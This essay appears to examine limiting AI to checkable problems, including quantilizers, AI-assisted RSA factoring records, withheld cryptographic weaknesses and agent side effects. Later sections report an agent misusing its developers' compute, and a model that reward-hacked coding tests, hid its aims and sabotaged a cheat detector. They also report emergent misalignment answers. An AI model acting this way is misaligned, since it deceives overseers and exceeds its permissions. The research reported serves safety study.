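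Picking from the top 1% is log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits of selection. The theorem oracle's 78 bits correspond to a factor of 2.6 × 10²³, so this kind of bound offers no protection in that case. The oracle's safety has to come from an argument that no pattern of giving up could do serious harm.

MIRI lists several weaknesses of quantilizers. Their results depend on the base distribution, and they do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. They also do badly in repeated decisions, because making ten in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a harmful sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing once among whole ten-step plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

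Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the bound also depends on what the score leaves out. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee available if the omitted part of an action's value can only be harmful or has a known upper limit, but it gives no guarantee if that part can be beneficial without limit. For example, suppose half of people's actions carry an unscored loss of 100 and the other half an unscored gain of 100. The average is zero, so people's behaviour looks harmless overall, but if the losing half scores better, a quantilizer that picks from the top 50% loses 100 every time.

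Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, while the real aim was to travel without falling over. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning got high scores but poor real results in all three, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with a program that imitated people, the quantilizer that used the top 1% was clearly better on the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task.

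These were small networks, each trained on between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations, so the results are weak evidence about a capable AI. A more basic obstacle is that training normally pushes a model towards the highest score it can reach. A writer at Forethought, replying to a reader of its newsletter, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Whether so limited an AI would be useful

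Critics of theorem oracles have long objected that such an AI might be safe and still make no difference. They argue that nobody had a plan for protecting the world that needed only a superhuman ability to tell which theorems have proofs. An agreement to build nothing else wouldn't help either, because everyone would have to keep to it indefinitely. The essay largely accepts this objection. It predicts that a solver for checkable problems would be much less efficient than other kinds of AI, and so wouldn't be a practical answer while companies are racing to build them.

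The results of 2026 weaken the first part of the objection. In 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, computer scientists joked that a proof of P = NP would earn all $7 million, because it would help find the other proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) recalls this joke and notes that AI now finds such proofs without P = NP. He can think of fewer and fewer real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still need it.

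In November Anthropic released a Lean-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls it the field's most important result of the year so far. Checked AI work on software includes lean-zip and the verified GPU kernels.

*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) discusses the problem of colouring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a graph of 1,581 points to show that four colours are not enough. OpenAI's model ruled out five by proving that any colouring with five colours would yield one of a more regular kind, and that no colouring of that kind exists. Gasarch had assumed that the model did it by finding a larger graph. Mathematicians would have learned from a theorem oracle that five colours are too few, but nothing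 about the new method.

Sometimes a yes-or-no answer provides most of the value. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed the basis of every result that assumed it, though Szeider's calculation shows that the algorithm itself has no practical use. A programmer who already has a program and a contract could also gain a lot from a trustworthy "proved". Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, gives the usual warning that the Lean statement may differ from the intended one.

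The verified programs are harder to fit into the scheme because each is one of many valid answers. A strict rule of one right answer would have excluded both lean-zip and the kernels. People would have to either write the code themselves and use the AI only to check it, or allow the AI some choice and restrict that choice at random.

People would also have to write the specification. The author hopes to turn this into a search problem too, by defining a measure of how closely a formal specification matches an English description and searching for a specification that scores above some threshold. But that measure would have gaps too, and a powerful search would find specifications that score well but mean something different from the description.

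The AI models that produced the mathematics and software described here weren't restricted in these ways. They had read human text, and people could read all of their output. Their results are strong evidence that checkable answers are valuable, but weak evidence that an AI could find them while working on scrambled graphs or under random constraints. The results don't affect the second part of the objection. The commenter who raised the missing password observes that people have now connected language models to the internet, though they would once have been reluctant to do so.

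## Effects that remain when the AI has no choice of answer

Suppose an AI is asked only questions with one right answer, and a checker confirms that every answer it gives is correct. The AI then has no choice of answer, but people can still use a correct answer to do harm. The search for the answer can also use up resources or interfere with other systems, and the training that made the AI good at such questions can change how it behaves elsewhere.

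### Factoring and RSA keys

A whole number has only one set of prime factors, and anyone can check them by multiplying. RSA, an encryption method from 1977, is secure only while nobody can find the factors of certain very large numbers.

Suppose someone publishes the number 8,633 and the exponent 5 as a public key. To send a message m, encoded as a number, another person computes m⁵ and sends the remainder after division by 8,633. The owner recovers m by raising that remainder to a secret power d and again taking the remainder after division by 8,633. An outsider who learns that 8,633 = 89 × 97 can multiply 88 by 96 to get 8,448, then find that d = 5,069 works because 5d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,448. The outsider can then read every message sent with that key.

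Real keys use much larger numbers. The company RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers in 1991 to measure progress in factoring. The record, set in February 2020, stood at 829 bits until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Gudipati (2026) recorded the result the next day in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude. Weis (2026) gives both factors in *RSA-896*. They end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

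AI agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and neither record required a new method of factoring. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, describes the result as "faster engineering, not a math break".

The records still matter for 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems use. For the best known method, the work needed to factor a large number N grows roughly as

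exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the RSA-896 run at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so a 1,024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years, or just over a month on 10,000 GPUs. This estimate is rough because the formula does not account for slowly changing factors or memory. It is consistent with Weis's view that many organizations with GPU data centres could now break such keys, as reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

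The price of factoring a 1,024-bit number may not have changed much since 2020, when a commenter on *RSA-250 Factored* put it at many millions of dollars. Lu's run used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $400,000 at market prices, and at that rate 900 GPU-years would cost about $27 million. But far more organizations now own enough hardware, and AI agents can do much of the specialist programming.

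The computation required may also fall further. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. By the formula above, a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896 and would take about a trillion GPU-years.

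### Weaknesses that nobody has published

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that AI had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies' researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. Three days earlier, the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, and two other government offices had announced that such discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

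Neither statement names the algorithms. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They also now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now, which suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 3, before the companies' statement, that according to experts there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Both accounts can be true, because a mathematical weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical.

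Outsiders have begun to guess what the companies found, even without the methods, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out that someone may have found an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. No official source has confirmed either account.

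A theorem oracle that hides its proofs would have the same problem. If the oracle reports that it has proved a cipher has a certain kind of weakness, an attacker learns that the weakness is worth searching for, and may learn where to start.

The response creates its own problems. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US government had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for moving its most important systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and 2035 for completing the move. The NSA now wants the owners of classified and military systems to move faster, and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for equipment they cannot yet upgrade. Soghoian warns that a rushed change costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Waiting is also risky, because adversaries are storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it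 later, and replacing a key does not protect messages they have already copied.

A result can change what people do even if it breaks nothing. In November Anthropic published theorems about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. One gives a quantum attack on certain lattice problems that scales better than earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from practical. The group still advised users to choose the highest security level they can support, and urged standards bodies to approve alternatives built on different mathematics.

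Anthropic and OpenAI defend the search for such weaknesses by arguing that it gives defenders time and that adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. This argument is good here because the weaknesses existed before anyone looked and replacement standards are ready. It would be much weaker if an answer enabled a harm nobody could prevent.

### More papers than people can read

Answers that are harmless individually can also cause trouble in large numbers. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the server where most mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

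Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. About 21,000 people posting two papers each could produce that many, so the limit restrains only the most prolific submitters.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its submission rules for 2027 because, its programme committee explained, AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names, and must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, and in November the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

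These totals don't show how many of the papers AI wrote, and many of the papers come without a machine-checked proof. If every paper had one, reviewers could stop looking for errors, which would save a lot of work. They would still have to decide which results matter, and someone would still have to understand the results before teaching or building on them. STOC's video requirement tests whether an author understands the paper, which a proof checker cannot do.

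### What the search uses and touches

Lu announced the factorization of RSA-260 by posting a 130-digit number and the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* noted that anyone could confirm the claim with a single division. But the division doesn't show how Lu found the number, and a factor computed on a network of hijacked computers would pass the same check. The article described the factorization as seemingly achieved without AI, while later coverage, including kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited graphics processors and AI agents.

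A search can take an enormous amount of computation even when its result is trivial to check. The RSA-896 run used 30 GPU-years in ten days, which is an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once. Both September records used idle machines, so they may have displaced little other work, but modern processors draw much more power when busy than when idle.

Mathematical searches can be larger still. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A single agent would need about 100 years of continuous work to match that total. The amount of search doesn't affect whether the computer-checked proof is valid.

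Other searches have cost much less. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found two new attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reported that finding each one cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

A search by AI agents can also affect systems unrelated to the question. *Let It Flow* (2025), which presents an agent model called ROME, reports that the agent used some of its developers' computing resources for purposes nobody had assigned. Security alerts during training led the developers to discover this. A checker that examined only the finished answers would have missed it, as it would have missed the unannounced upload in the GPU kernel project.

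These reports show that an agent can cause side effects even when it has no choice of final answer, as long as it has tools and some freedom in how it uses them. A fixed factoring program has far less of this freedom, because it runs the same steps on whatever machines its operators provide. The reports are isolated cases, so they don't show how often such side effects occur.

### What a model learns from cheating on tests

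AI models become good at checkable problems largely through reinforcement learning on them, and faulty checkers can reward cheating, as they did with GPU benchmarks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether learning to cheat on coding tests also changes a model's behaviour in other settings.

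The researchers started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They told it about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its instructions or by training it further on invented documents that described these cheats. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing ones where the cheats worked.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time, though nothing in the training had rewarded it for sabotage or for hiding its aims.

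Ordinary safety training on prompts that resembled chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in chats would have thought the misbehavior was gone.

Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

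The inoculation result suggests why the behaviour spread. In the text a model learns from, people who cheat often do other bad things too, so rewarding forbidden cheating may strengthen the whole pattern. If the instructions permit the cheating, it no longer fits that pattern. The test scores could not have revealed the problem, because two models that cheated on nearly every task behaved very differently elsewhere.

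A separate line of research supports this explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, although the code was the same. This experiment used examples to imitate rather than rewards, so it does not directly repeat Anthropic's result.

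Anthropic's researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks would work, which makes cheating far more common than in a carefully built training run. Their percentages are therefore not estimates for commercial models. Models also discover loopholes without such help, as the theorem prover LongCat did in Lean, but that does not show that each such model became worse behaved in general.

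If the checkers were perfect throughout training, no cheating would succeed, so the AI would have none to learn from and this particular effect should not arise. But a developer would need perfect checkers for the millions of attempts made in training as well as for the questions people ask afterwards, and some of Tan's Dafny contracts were far from perfect.

If a model picked up bad habits in training, it couldn't express them in its answers to questions with only one right answer. It could still act on them during the search if it had tools. The safety of the search therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

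### Limits, isolation and better training

One reply is that ordinary engineering can deal with the effects of search and training. Operators can give a search a fixed budget and run it on machines with no outside connection, and developers can repair faulty training tasks and test models more widely.

This is largely right for the search. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the agents that attacked HAWK worked together in an isolated environment, with occasional human guidance. Factoring is even easier to contain, because once an agent has adapted the software, people can inspect it and run it on isolated machines without the agent.

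Operators have to restrict what the agent can reach as well as cap its total computing resources. ROME's developers had already provided the resources that the agent misused, so a cap alone would not have prevented the misuse. The safest restriction is to block everything by default and allow only what the search needs. This works best when the search needs very little. An agent that has to read recent papers, install software or share a cluster with other users needs more access, and each permission can have side effects.

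The case for better training is promising but less complete. Inoculation prompting left 10% to 25% of the misbehaviour, and it does not stop the cheating itself. Repairing the checker can stop cheating, at least when it uses tricks the developers have noticed, and it largely did so for LongCat. But whether training appears to have removed misbehaviour depends on the tests used, as the difference between chats and agent tasks showed. Isolation has the advantage that it can work even if the training failed.

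None of these measures changes what a correct answer lets people do. That depends on which questions they ask and who sees the results. The companies, for example, limited who saw their cryptographic findings. They told the government first, withheld the methods and gave users some time to change their systems. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move to new standards.

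Screening the questions is harder if people also disguise them from the AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but a model can help enforce such a rule only if it can recognise a forbidden request. An AI that saw only scrambled graphs could not tell that a solution would reveal a private key, so people would have to do all the screening beforehand.
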